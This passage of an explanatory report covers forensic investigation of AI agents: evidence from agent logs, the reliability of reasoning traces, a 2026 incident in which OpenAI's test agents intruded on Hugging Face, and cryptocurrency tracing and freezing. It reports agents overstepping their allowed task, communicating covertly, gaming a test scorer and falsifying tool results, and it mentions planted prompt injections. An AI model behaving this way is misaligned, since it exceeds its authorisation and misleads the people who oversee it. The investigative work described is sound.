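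While the runtime logs still exist, the examiner can check the transcripts against them. If a tool call appears in a log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with published studies of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, and of ChatGPT's mobile app. All the AI-specific evidence in those studies fitted the five classes, but the reasoning and action classes were almost empty for both programs. This was expected for the app, which is not an agent. For AutoGen, earlier researchers had not looked for such evidence, and the developers had begun to phase out runtime logging. The OpenClaw study is also narrow, since it covers only the disk contents of one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system.

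### From configuration to a timeline

Gruber and Hilgert establish how the agent was configured before they examine what it did. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its settings, so the last backup before March 4 shows approximately which settings were in force that day. An examiner can also compare backups to see when somebody gave the agent a new tool or changed its model.

Establishing what the agent knew is harder because its memory files change as it works. An examiner can work back to an earlier version of a file using the agent's reads and edits in the transcript, but the transcript won't show changes the operator made in a text editor. The examiner should also look for points where OpenClaw replaced a long conversation with a summary. If the summary left out the supplier's warning, the agent may have gone on selling because it no longer had that information.

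The examiner next reviews the communications. Messages sent through Telegram include the sender's name and account number, which may identify the operator. The examiner also has to distinguish what the agent recorded from what its user could see. With some models, OpenClaw hides the reasoning and the details of tool calls from the user, so an operator might truthfully say that they never saw the failed orders.

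The examiner can then put the events in order. OpenClaw gives each tool call a code that also appears on its result, so the two are easy to match. An invented timeline for the shop might look like this:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 09:00 | Message | The operator writes: "Keep the shop going while I'm away" |
| March 4, 11:20 | Tool result | The supplier replies that it has no lamps |
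| March 4, 11:21 | Reasoning summary | The agent expects new stock soon and leaves the shop open |
| March 4, 11:40 | Tool call | The agent accepts a payment of $90 |
| March 9, 08:00 | Schedule log | The agent renews an advertisement, with no message from a person beforehand |

The examiner waits until this point to judge how far a person instructed each act, using the four classes that Gruber and Hilgert propose. The agent derived the March 4 payment from an ambiguous instruction, since keeping a shop going could mean taking orders or only answering customers. The advertisement looks like the agent's own idea, unless the operator set up the schedule in February, in which case a person ordered the renewal. If nobody can tell who created the schedule, the examiner should say so.

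### Why the same input may lead to a different act

OpenClaw can handle the same request in different ways, whereas a conventional program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it could either create a scheduled job or add a line to a file of periodic tasks. They could not make it behave the same way on every run, even after holding constant everything they could control.

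An agent may behave differently from one run to the next for three reasons. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may reason differently and pick another tool. The software also gives the model slightly different text on each call, because the memory files have changed since the last one. Finally, websites and other outside services return different responses at different times. But the settings, stored credentials and folder layout stayed the same across runs, so an examiner can rely on finding them in the same place.

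A single rerun therefore proves little. Suppose an examiner gives the shop's agent the supplier's message 20 times, and it keeps selling in 14 of the runs. The agent can evidently do this without being told to, but somebody may still have told it to in March. If it stopped selling in all 20 runs, the true probability that it keeps selling could still be as high as about 14%, because an agent with that probability would still stop in all 20 runs about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

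The examiner also needs the same model, which the vendor may have changed or retired. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, dated record that links an output to the model version, settings and documents used to produce it. No such mechanism is in general use, so an outsider usually has to rely on the vendor to say which version was running.

### What a reasoning trace can prove

A reasoning trace may be the best evidence of why an agent acted, but it can omit factors that influenced the action. Gruber and Hilgert cite 2025 research, some of it by model vendors, in which cues that had shaped models' answers were often missing from their traces. Researchers can test for such omissions by asking a model the same question twice, adding a hint at a particular answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer and the hint doesn't appear in its trace, the trace has left out a cause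 of the answer.

Traces are more reliable when the task is hard. METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason in writing to make use of a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. A trace should therefore be better evidence of a complicated plan than of a simple choice. If the shop's agent had devised different excuses for 200 buyers, its reasoning would probably show the plan, but it might not show a mere inclination to keep accepting payments.

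The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face offers some support for this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating on their test. A search for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning from the automated scorer found none. But the agents seem to have assumed the scorer would not read their reasoning. An agent that expects an investigator to read its reasoning may write differently.

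METR had the full traces, while most investigators will get only the vendor's summaries. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, insightful and comprehensive, but the vendor keeps the full reasoning, so outsiders can't check what a summary omits. An examiner should use a trace as a lead and look for other evidence that confirms it. If the trace mentions an empty warehouse, for example, there should be a message from the supplier.

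### What an operator, a vendor and an outsider can conclude

Investigators of the same incident may reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction.

The vendor has the model and its training data, so it can link the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted examples used to fine-tune the model. The firm operating the assistant has the instructions, logs and documents. It can show that a suspicious document does not produce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as intended, so it can report a finding with medium confidence. A regulator with only the inputs and outputs can show a harmful pattern, but cannot tell whether the cause is in the model or in something the model read. The vendor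 has also updated the model by then, so the regulator's confidence is low.

This ranking makes sense for explaining why a model behaves as it does, but it may be reversed for establishing what happened in the outside world. A vendor that understands its model perfectly still doesn't know whether a parcel left the warehouse, while the operator may have the courier's receipt and the buyer knows whether it arrived. The most confident report on the shop would combine evidence from all three parties and state whose evidence supports each claim.

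Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise investigators to consider that the system may have caused harm while working as designed, without being attacked or corrupted, which is easy to forget after a loss. Their procedure is a sensible starting point, but nobody has yet tested it on a body of real investigations.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as an investigation

The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without learning who was behind it. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's technical report and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

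| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After a server fails, responders find that an intruder has gained administrator rights on it, take it offline and preserve its storage |
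| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 9–13 | Agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later recovers from its logs |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system and names no culprit |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI leads to another run of the hacking test |
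| July 20 | The two companies match their evidence |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, and Fortune (2026) reports that every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. The number of actions was therefore a poor measure of the damage. The use of this setting is also evidence about the agent's intent, since an agent trying to cause damage would have had little reason to use it.

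By July 16 the company could describe the intrusion in detail and had reported it to the police, but it did not know who was behind it. The next day it was in contact with OpenAI, and apparently neither company suspected the connection.

OpenAI's responders found the link between its agents and the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On July 20 they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response. This match was weak evidence by itself, because some Hugging Face credentials were publicly exposed and two intruders could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an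 OpenAI server and the same outside account, and all three were very unlikely to match by coincidence.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its responders had linked unusual activity to the hacking test 12 days before the first action that Hugging Face recovered. On July 5 they correctly preserved the failed server's storage, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The tests resumed two days later.

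The agents' motive became clearer only when people examined their reasoning. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas The Decoder described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, so solutions would have been of little use to them. Hugging Face could not have established their motive from its server logs, because an agent looking for answers and one studying the scorer might open the same files.

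METR also found that the agents' instructions limited them to attacking a specified target by a specified method, and that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. So no human had ordered the attack, but other agents assigned parts of the work, and some agents may have treated those assignments as instructions.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices over three visits in July and August. They had to decide how far to trust records that OpenAI itself had selected.

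The reviewers tested whether the records were complete. By the second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers drew 100 random messages from the board where the agents had communicated and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the matching transcripts for only three of those. A larger test by OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

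OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to an agent. METR concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one message in 100 not linked to an agent, the true figure could also be about 95%, but the improvement was large either way.

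Investigators could use the same test in the shop case by searching the vendor's records for 50 chats that buyers had saved. If only 15 turned up, the shop was probably using other accounts or vendors, and a conclusion based on this vendor's records would miss most of what the agent did.

The reviewers also had to estimate when events happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for steps where the transcript recorded the time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, the estimate for step 220 would be 14:10. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Half of the roughly 139,000 estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times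 tended to cluster, so errors may be larger for events far from any known time. An examiner shouldn't rely on these estimates to decide which of two nearly simultaneous events came first.

Some doubts remained even with nearly complete records. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool results, mostly in small and obvious tests. The reviewers also never learned why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the reviewers from rerunning the model in experiments that might have settled some questions about causes.

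The review was less independent than a court-ordered examination would be. OpenAI set the dates the review covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

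### Using AI to sort the evidence

One person would need about 147 hours to read the log's 17,600 actions at 30 seconds each. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log instead. The agents took hours rather than days to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face ran the model in-house, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching an outside vendor.

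The reviewers at OpenAI depended on AI even more, because many of their transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each relevant passage, it explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then investigated the most important passages and a random sample of the rest.

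The AI analysts' results were useful but unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, so the reviewers could check only part of their work.

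METR could not rule out deliberate deception either. The reviewers were judging the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Investigators who can use another vendor's model should have it repeat at least the most important searches. Two models can still make the same mistake, so people need to check the results too.

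The most important check is to require a reference to the original record for every claim, and to have a person read that record before the claim goes into a report. This catches invented events but not missed ones, which the examiner can look for by reading a random sample of the entries the AI dismissed. If a sample of 300 contains nothing important, the examiner can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dismissed entries matter. In a log with 17,000 dismissed entries, up to 170 could still be important, so the examiner should also read the log around the critical moments in full.

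The examiner can also test the AI on events the examiner already knows about. In the shop case, the buyers' receipts show when 200 payments were made. If the AI finds only 180 of them in the agent's records, the examiner should find out what happened to the other 20 before trusting the AI's statement that the agent never ordered a lamp.

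## Following and freezing the agent's money

The buyers' receipts show that the shop took $18,000, but not where the money is now or who can spend it. Both depend on how the agent holds its money.

### How agents hold and spend money

An agent can pay with a card its operator has delegated to it, usually with a spending limit. The card issuer knows the cardholder, records every purchase and can block the card immediately. An agent can also draw on a balance at a payment firm, marketplace or wallet platform. That company moves the money when the agent's software presents a valid access code, so it can usually identify the account holder and refuse a payment.

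No company holds the funds in a self-held cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet is essentially a private key, and whoever has the key can sign transfers. If the agent's software stores the key, the agent can pay anyone at any hour, and nobody has to approve the payment or know who the operator is.

Outsiders can count agents' payments only where they appear on a public ledger. The most widely used system of that kind is x402, in which a purchase goes as follows:

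1. The agent asks a website for something it sells, such as a data lookup. The website replies with a price and a payment address.
2. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency.
3. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the ledger and pays the network fee.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the ledger Base in the 280 days to June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Most were not ordinary trade. In 21%, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Only $187,861 could be shown to have reached a service that the researchers could name, though independent spending could have been as high as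 $20.3 million. Agents' real purchases through x402 on Base are therefore still small.

The ledger doesn't show whether an agent made a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer. The ledger lists the facilitator as the transaction's sender, so an investigator has to check who signed the authorisation. Otherwise, they would attribute the payments of thousands of customers to one company.

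Investigators have to find the link between a wallet and an agent elsewhere. In the shop case, the buyers' chats contain the payment address. The agent's files may contain the transaction number of each transfer it signed. Some agents are also listed in a public registry, which *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used to find their wallets.

### Tracing on Bitcoin

A Bitcoin wallet holds separate sums from earlier payments rather than a single account balance, and it spends each sum whole, like a banknote. Suppose someone has 0.3 bitcoin at address A and 0.4 at address B, and wants to pay a seller 0.6. The transaction uses both sums as inputs, sends 0.6 to the seller and returns 0.1 in change to a new address, C.

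When a transaction spends from addresses A and B, the keys for both must sign it, so the shared-input method infers that one person probably controls both addresses. If a later transaction spends from both A and D, D joins the group, or cluster. A court opinion quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy traces the idea to the paper that first described Bitcoin. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) explains that the method works so well partly because people reuse addresses and combine sums when they don't have to.

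Clustering addresses by shared transaction inputs fails when strangers deliberately build one transaction together, a privacy technique called CoinJoin. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) therefore removes such transactions before clustering. The paper also avoids other clustering methods because they produce too many false links.

One of those other methods is to guess which output is the change (C in this example). A wrong guess puts the seller's address in the buyer's cluster, along with every address already linked to the seller. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, found that nobody had rigorously evaluated these methods. To test them, they built a set of transactions whose change output was known. They also looked for ways to avoid wrongly merging large clusters.

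### Tracing on account-based ledgers

Most stablecoins, including the one the shop's buyers used, run on ledgers such as Ethereum, Base or Tron, which keep a balance for each account. An ordinary transfer comes from one account and needs one signature, so investigators have no shared inputs to compare. *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) reviews the alternatives, which depend on how people behave.

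The most useful alternative relies on exchanges, businesses where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An exchange typically gives each customer a deposit address and moves whatever arrives there into its main wallet. In an example from *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020), a Binance customer sent about 174.66 ether to such an address, and Binance moved it to its main wallet soon afterwards.

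*Tutela* (2022) finds these deposit addresses automatically. It looks for an account that receives a sum and forwards nearly the same sum to a known exchange wallet within a set time. If several wallets send money to the same deposit address, they probably have the same owner.

That inference can be badly wrong when the agent runs a shop. If the agent had told all 200 buyers to pay into its deposit address at an exchange, the method would treat 200 strangers as one person. An investigator has to check whether the senders look like customers before linking them.

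Wallets may also share a funder. A new Ethereum wallet normally needs some ether for network fees, and whoever supplied it may control the wallet. This clue is weaker for agents because, with x402, the facilitator pays the fee. Ling and colleagues also point out that wallet platforms legitimately fund many customers' agents from one treasury, so they instead check whether the money returns to the funder, which would not normally happen after a genuine sale.

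Some people use the same key on several ledgers, which links their addresses across those ledgers. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026) used these links to extend Bitcoin address clusters to other ledgers, and grouped 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters. An agent that generates a new key for each ledger would leave no such link.

### Following the $18,000

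Suppose the shop gave its buyers four payment addresses, and each received 50 payments totaling $4,500. On March 10, all four addresses sent their balances to a collecting wallet. At 09:12 the next day, the collecting wallet sent the $18,000 to another address, D. At 09:40, D forwarded it to a wallet that tracing firms label as an exchange's main wallet.

| Link | What the ledger proves | What needs other evidence |
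|---|---|---|
| Buyers to the four wallets | 200 transfers of $90 | That the shop used these wallets: the buyers' chats |
| Four wallets to the collecting wallet | Four transfers of $4,500 | That one operator controls all five: inferred from the pattern |
| Collecting wallet to D | One transfer of $18,000 | That D is a deposit address: inferred from the sweep at 09:40 |
| D to a named person | Nothing | The exchange's customer file |
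| That person to the shop | Nothing | Login records, bank withdrawals, the agent's files |

The transfers all happened, but the inferences drawn from them could be wrong. The collecting wallet might belong to a payment processor that serves many shops. D might belong to a lamp supplier the agent paid, in which case the exchange's file would identify a witness rather than the operator. An investigator should check whether the collecting wallet also received money from unrelated shops, and whether the agent had ordered anything before March 11.

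Once subpoenaed, the exchange can check D against its records and name the customer. The ledger is of little use after 09:40 because the exchange pools its customers' money, so an $18,000 withdrawal from the main wallet at 09:45 could belong to any of them.

The sums are rarely this simple. If the collecting wallet already held $6,000 from other sources and sent only $12,000 to D, nobody could tell from the ledger whose dollars had moved. A court would have to choose between rules for dividing the transfer. A proportional rule would treat three quarters of it, $9,000, as the buyers' money, while a rule that the oldest money leaves first would treat $6,000 as theirs.

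### How often tracing is wrong

The available error rates are low, but they are for Bitcoin and come with large caveats. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) checked 1,013 addresses linked to ransomware payments against a second tracing firm's data and found eight suspected false positives, or 0.8%. Nobody has a complete list of real ransomware payments to check against, so any errors the two firms share would go undetected.

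Even a few misclassified addresses can cause a large error. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) checked the clusters of 8,816 addresses associated with cybercrime against a database of known services. It flagged 58 addresses, 57 of which were wallets at exchanges. An analyst who expanded one of those into its full cluster would count the exchange's other customers as part of the crime. The database covered only some services, so the comparison probably missed other addresses like these.

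These figures don't apply to the deposit-address method, which produces different errors. Errors also build up along a trail. If three inferred links each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole trail would have about an 86% chance of being right.

American courts have accepted tracing evidence anyway. Prosecutors used software from the tracing firm Chainalysis against Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that pools users' coins to hide where they came from. The defence objected that the software had no known error rate. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that an error rate is one of four flexible factors judges consider, so its absence doesn't automatically exclude the evidence. The trial court noted that a patient person could check the shared-input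 results by hand. In September 2026, an appeals court found the evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

The rulings are reasonable for the shared-input method, but a court should be more careful with a trail that depends on a firm's private labels, which a defendant can't check against the public ledger.

### Exchange checks and the travel rule

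The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, which require exchanges to be licensed or registered and to identify their customers (FATF, 2026). Its "travel rule" also requires exchanges to include the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer, so that the receiving business knows whose money it is.

Many jurisdictions have passed a law to implement the travel rule but have no record of applying it. In FATF's July 2026 review, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed such a law, up from 85 of 117 a year earlier, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued any findings or taken any supervisory or enforcement action over it. That leaves 36 jurisdictions, about a third of those surveyed, with both a law and some record of applying it. There is a similar gap in licensing, where 95 of 130 jurisdictions required a licence or registration and 76 had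 granted one.

The rule would help little with the shop's first transfers even if every country enforced it. A buyer's exchange knows who the buyer is, but when the money goes to a self-held wallet, no business is there to receive those details or report anything suspicious. When the collecting wallet pays into D, no business supplies details about the sender. The rule becomes useful if the operator then moves the money to a second exchange, whose records should name the first exchange's customer.

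An exchange's customer file can also lead to the wrong person. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered €460 million from more than 5,000 victims. According to FATF, the network moved money through exchange accounts in different names. Investigators should therefore ask for login addresses and withdrawal records as well as the account holder's passport.

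### Freezing stablecoins

A smart contract, which is a program on the ledger, records a stablecoin's balances. Many issuers keep a key that lets them add an address to a blocked list, which the program checks before each transfer. Once an address is on the list, the agent can no longer transfer the coins at that address. Some issuers can also destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements to the authorities. Issuers don't need the agent's private key to freeze or replace the coins.

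The shop's takings could have been frozen until 09:12 on March 11, while they were still in the collecting wallet. Once they reached D, it was better to ask the exchange to hold the customer's balance, since freezing the exchange's main wallet would have locked up other customers' money. A freeze also gives the operator a reason to come forward, because someone has to explain where the $18,000 came from to get it back.

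However, the agent may move the money before the issuer can freeze it. It could exchange the stablecoins for ether in under a minute, and ether has no issuer to freeze it. So before a freeze, investigators should avoid doing anything that might alert the agent, such as asking it about refunds.

Stablecoins now feature in most of the illicit activity that analysts identify on public ledgers, according to FATF, so the power to freeze them has become one of the more important in this field. The accounting firm BDO says a US rule on money laundering and sanctions controls for stablecoin issuers is due to take effect by January 18, 2027.

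FATF describes how an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion. The group responded by launching its own dollar stablecoin, which it advertised as immune to freezing. A fraudulent shop could hardly persuade ordinary buyers to pay in such a coin. It could convert its takings into one, but it would later need to find someone willing to accept the coin.

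### When only the agent holds the key

A court can order the forfeiture of money in a wallet, but the order doesn't move the money. If no issuer can freeze the coins, someone with the key has to sign a transfer, so what the police can do depends on where the key is.

| Where the key is | How authorities could take the money | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a wallet platform | Order the platform to transfer it | The platform is in a country that won't help |
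| In a file on the agent's server | Copy the key and sign a transfer | The operator has another copy and moves the money first |
| Only in the server's working memory | Save the memory while the server is running | Someone switches the server off and the key is gone |
| In protected hardware that never releases it | Get the software there to sign | The software accepts instructions from nobody |

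When police seize the server, they have to move the coins to a wallet of their own immediately, because anyone with another copy of the key can still move them. They should also copy the server, including its memory, before anyone shuts the agent down, in case the only copy of the key is there.

Suspending the agent's account at its model vendor stops the agent from deciding to make new payments, but it doesn't affect the key that signs transfers. Simple scripts on the server could keep using that key to move money.

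Investigators might also get the agent to send the money back. A buyer can ask for a refund, and an honest but badly run agent might pay it. Planting hidden instructions to make the agent empty its wallet would be much closer to hacking, and the police should get a judge's permission before trying it.

If the key is in protected hardware and the coins have no issuer, there may be no way to recover the money. The buyers could win a judgment for $18,000 and see the balance on the public ledger, but still be unable to collect the money.

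### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

Courts have already dealt with software whose owners claimed that nobody was in charge. From 2019 an American company, bZeroX LLC, ran a trading program on Ethereum that anyone with a wallet could use to make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct the funds.

In August 2021 the company transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation, later called Ooki DAO, whose members voted with tokens. The trading program kept running and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond the agency's enforcement powers.

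The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 but had nowhere to deliver the papers. The DAO had no physical address and no publicly identifiable people, according to the law firm Proskauer. The agency put the summons and complaint in the help chat box on its website and posted a notice in its online forum. Orrick (2022), the federal judge in the case, approved this method of service on October 3 and held that it had taken effect on September 22.

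Four outside groups asked the judge to reconsider. Under the CFTC's theory, every voter was a member with unlimited liability, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. After it emerged that the CFTC knew who two of the token holders were, Judge Orrick required it to serve them as well, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022). In December he concluded that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued in its own name. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022) reports that he also left the CFTC free to sue the organisation instead of its token holders.

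Ooki DAO never appeared in court. Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the law's definition of a "person" includes an association. The court had jurisdiction because Ooki DAO served American users, its token holders had voted from the United States, and its founders had acted for it there. The court also found that Ooki DAO had broken the law by offering unregistered trading and failing to check its customers' identities. It imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website closed. The order also bound the site's web host and domain seller.

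The case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the defendant defaulted and the judge accepted the CFTC's factual claims without a trial. The ruling also depended on people having joined together in an association. A single agent that acts for nobody is not an association, so a court would need another defendant.

The buyers could easily serve legal papers through the shop's chat box, but the agent might be the only reader, and a court might reasonably doubt that the message had informed any human. Ooki DAO, by contrast, had a forum where its members could see the notice. Because sending legal papers to an agent is risky, the buyers should also get the wallet frozen before they serve them.

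### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool that holds many identical deposits. Later the user withdraws 1 ether to a new address by submitting a mathematical proof that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which one. If any of 100 deposits could be the user's, an observer with no other information has a 1% chance of picking the right one.

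*Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) starts with careless users, who can be traced because they withdrew to the same address they had deposited from. An agent told to use a new address each time would avoid that mistake.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. Six users sued. The Treasury's powers covered "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. The developers had given up their ability to change the smart contracts for the main pools in 2020, and in November 2024 an appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that such unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal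 in court*.

Prosecutors meanwhile charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers. In 2025 a jury convicted him on a count of money transmitting but reached no verdict on the laundering and sanctions charges. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports Storm. Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set a retrial on the other charges for April 26, 2027, but a motion for acquittal is still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

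The DeFi Education Fund argues that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". This exaggerates the threat, since prosecutors pointed to the business around the code, including the website through which most people used it. But people who publish software for running agents have a legitimate reason to worry. A programmer who releases such software and does nothing more should not be held responsible for a shop that a stranger runs with it.

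*Van Loon* would rarely protect an agent's operator. Somebody can usually change an agent's instructions or switch off its server, and the stablecoins in its wallet are property under any ordinary definition. The ruling matters more if someone builds an agent's payment rules into a contract that nobody can alter. The authorities could still act against the money and the people, but nobody could comply with an order to change the code.

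### The financial-privacy objection

A public ledger exposes far more than a bank statement, because anyone who learns a person's wallet address can read every payment that wallet ever made. A person's agent adds to this exposure if it pays a few cents for each article or medical lookup, because the ledger permanently records which sites it used and when.

Mixers are one answer, and the US Treasury now accepts that they have honest uses. Its March 2026 report was the first official filing to Congress to say so, according to Coinlive. People who use a mixer for privacy may still worry about prosecution. At a hearing in Storm's case, a prosecutor implied that users could be liable if their money had mixed with criminal money, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

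FinCEN (2026), the Treasury's financial crimes unit, withdrew two proposed rules on October 5. One would have required banks and exchanges to keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transfers involving self-held wallets. The other, which was meant to fight ransomware (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*), would have imposed special requirements on dealings with mixers. A March Treasury report shows why investigators wanted the mixer rule. It estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $2.8 billion between January 2024 and September 2025, according to Briefly's *U.S. Treasury Recognizes Legitimate Uses For Crypto Mixers*, which also says that mixers commonly help such thieves break the money trail.

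The best reply to the privacy objection is to require a name only where money enters or leaves an exchange, and to let investigators see it only with legal process. In the shop case, that would expose one customer and none of the 200 buyers. Freezes also need limits, because an issuer can lock an innocent merchant's money without a judge's approval. An emergency freeze could expire after ten days unless a court extended it.

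This compromise relies on criminals eventually wanting ordinary money. An agent is less likely to need it than a person, because it could spend cryptocurrency directly on servers and model calls. At an assumed $16 an hour for an eight-chip server, $18,000 would keep an open-weight model running for about 47 days without the use of an exchange, and only the company renting out the server could ask who was paying.

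## Working out whom the agent dealt with and who caused the harm

Tracing the shop's $18,000 identifies only the parties that received money. The agent may also have dealt with a supplier that turned down an order, or with another agent that gave it bad information. An investigator needs a list of every party the agent dealt with to find witnesses and work out who contributed to the harm.

### Building a list of counterparties

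Four kinds of record each reveal some counterparties and miss others.

| Record | What it adds to the list | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Names, accounts and addresses of people and agents | One person may write from several accounts |
| Tool calls | Websites and services the agent contacted | A site may host many separate sellers |
| Payments | Wallets, merchants and bank accounts | A payment firm may stand between the agent and the real recipient |
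| Delegations | Sub-agents, and outside agents that took on work | An outside agent may have passed the work on |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that logs of exchanges between agents record both agents' identities, the task and the larger task it came from, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. An investigator can sort such a log by recipient and, within minutes, identify many of the parties the agent dealt with.

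Records of tool calls need extra fields. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes recording which outside host the agent contacted, who owns that host, whose account the agent used and whether the agent changed anything there. The last field separates, for example, a supplier that took an order from the hundreds of pages the agent only read. Those pages still belong on a secondary list, because one of them may have contained instructions that the agent followed. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

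The same counterparty may appear under several names. The lamp supplier could be a web domain in the tool calls, "Mara" in the messages and a wallet address in the payments. An investigator should merge these entries only if a record connects them, such as an invoice that came from the domain and lists the wallet address. One person may also own many agents. Researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents.

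Some agents present better identification. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to find and message each other, each agent has a card describing itself. According to *PCM* (2026), the current version of A2A lets the card's owner sign the card. If the shop's agent saved a signed card, the investigator can check which key signed it and then look for the key's owner.

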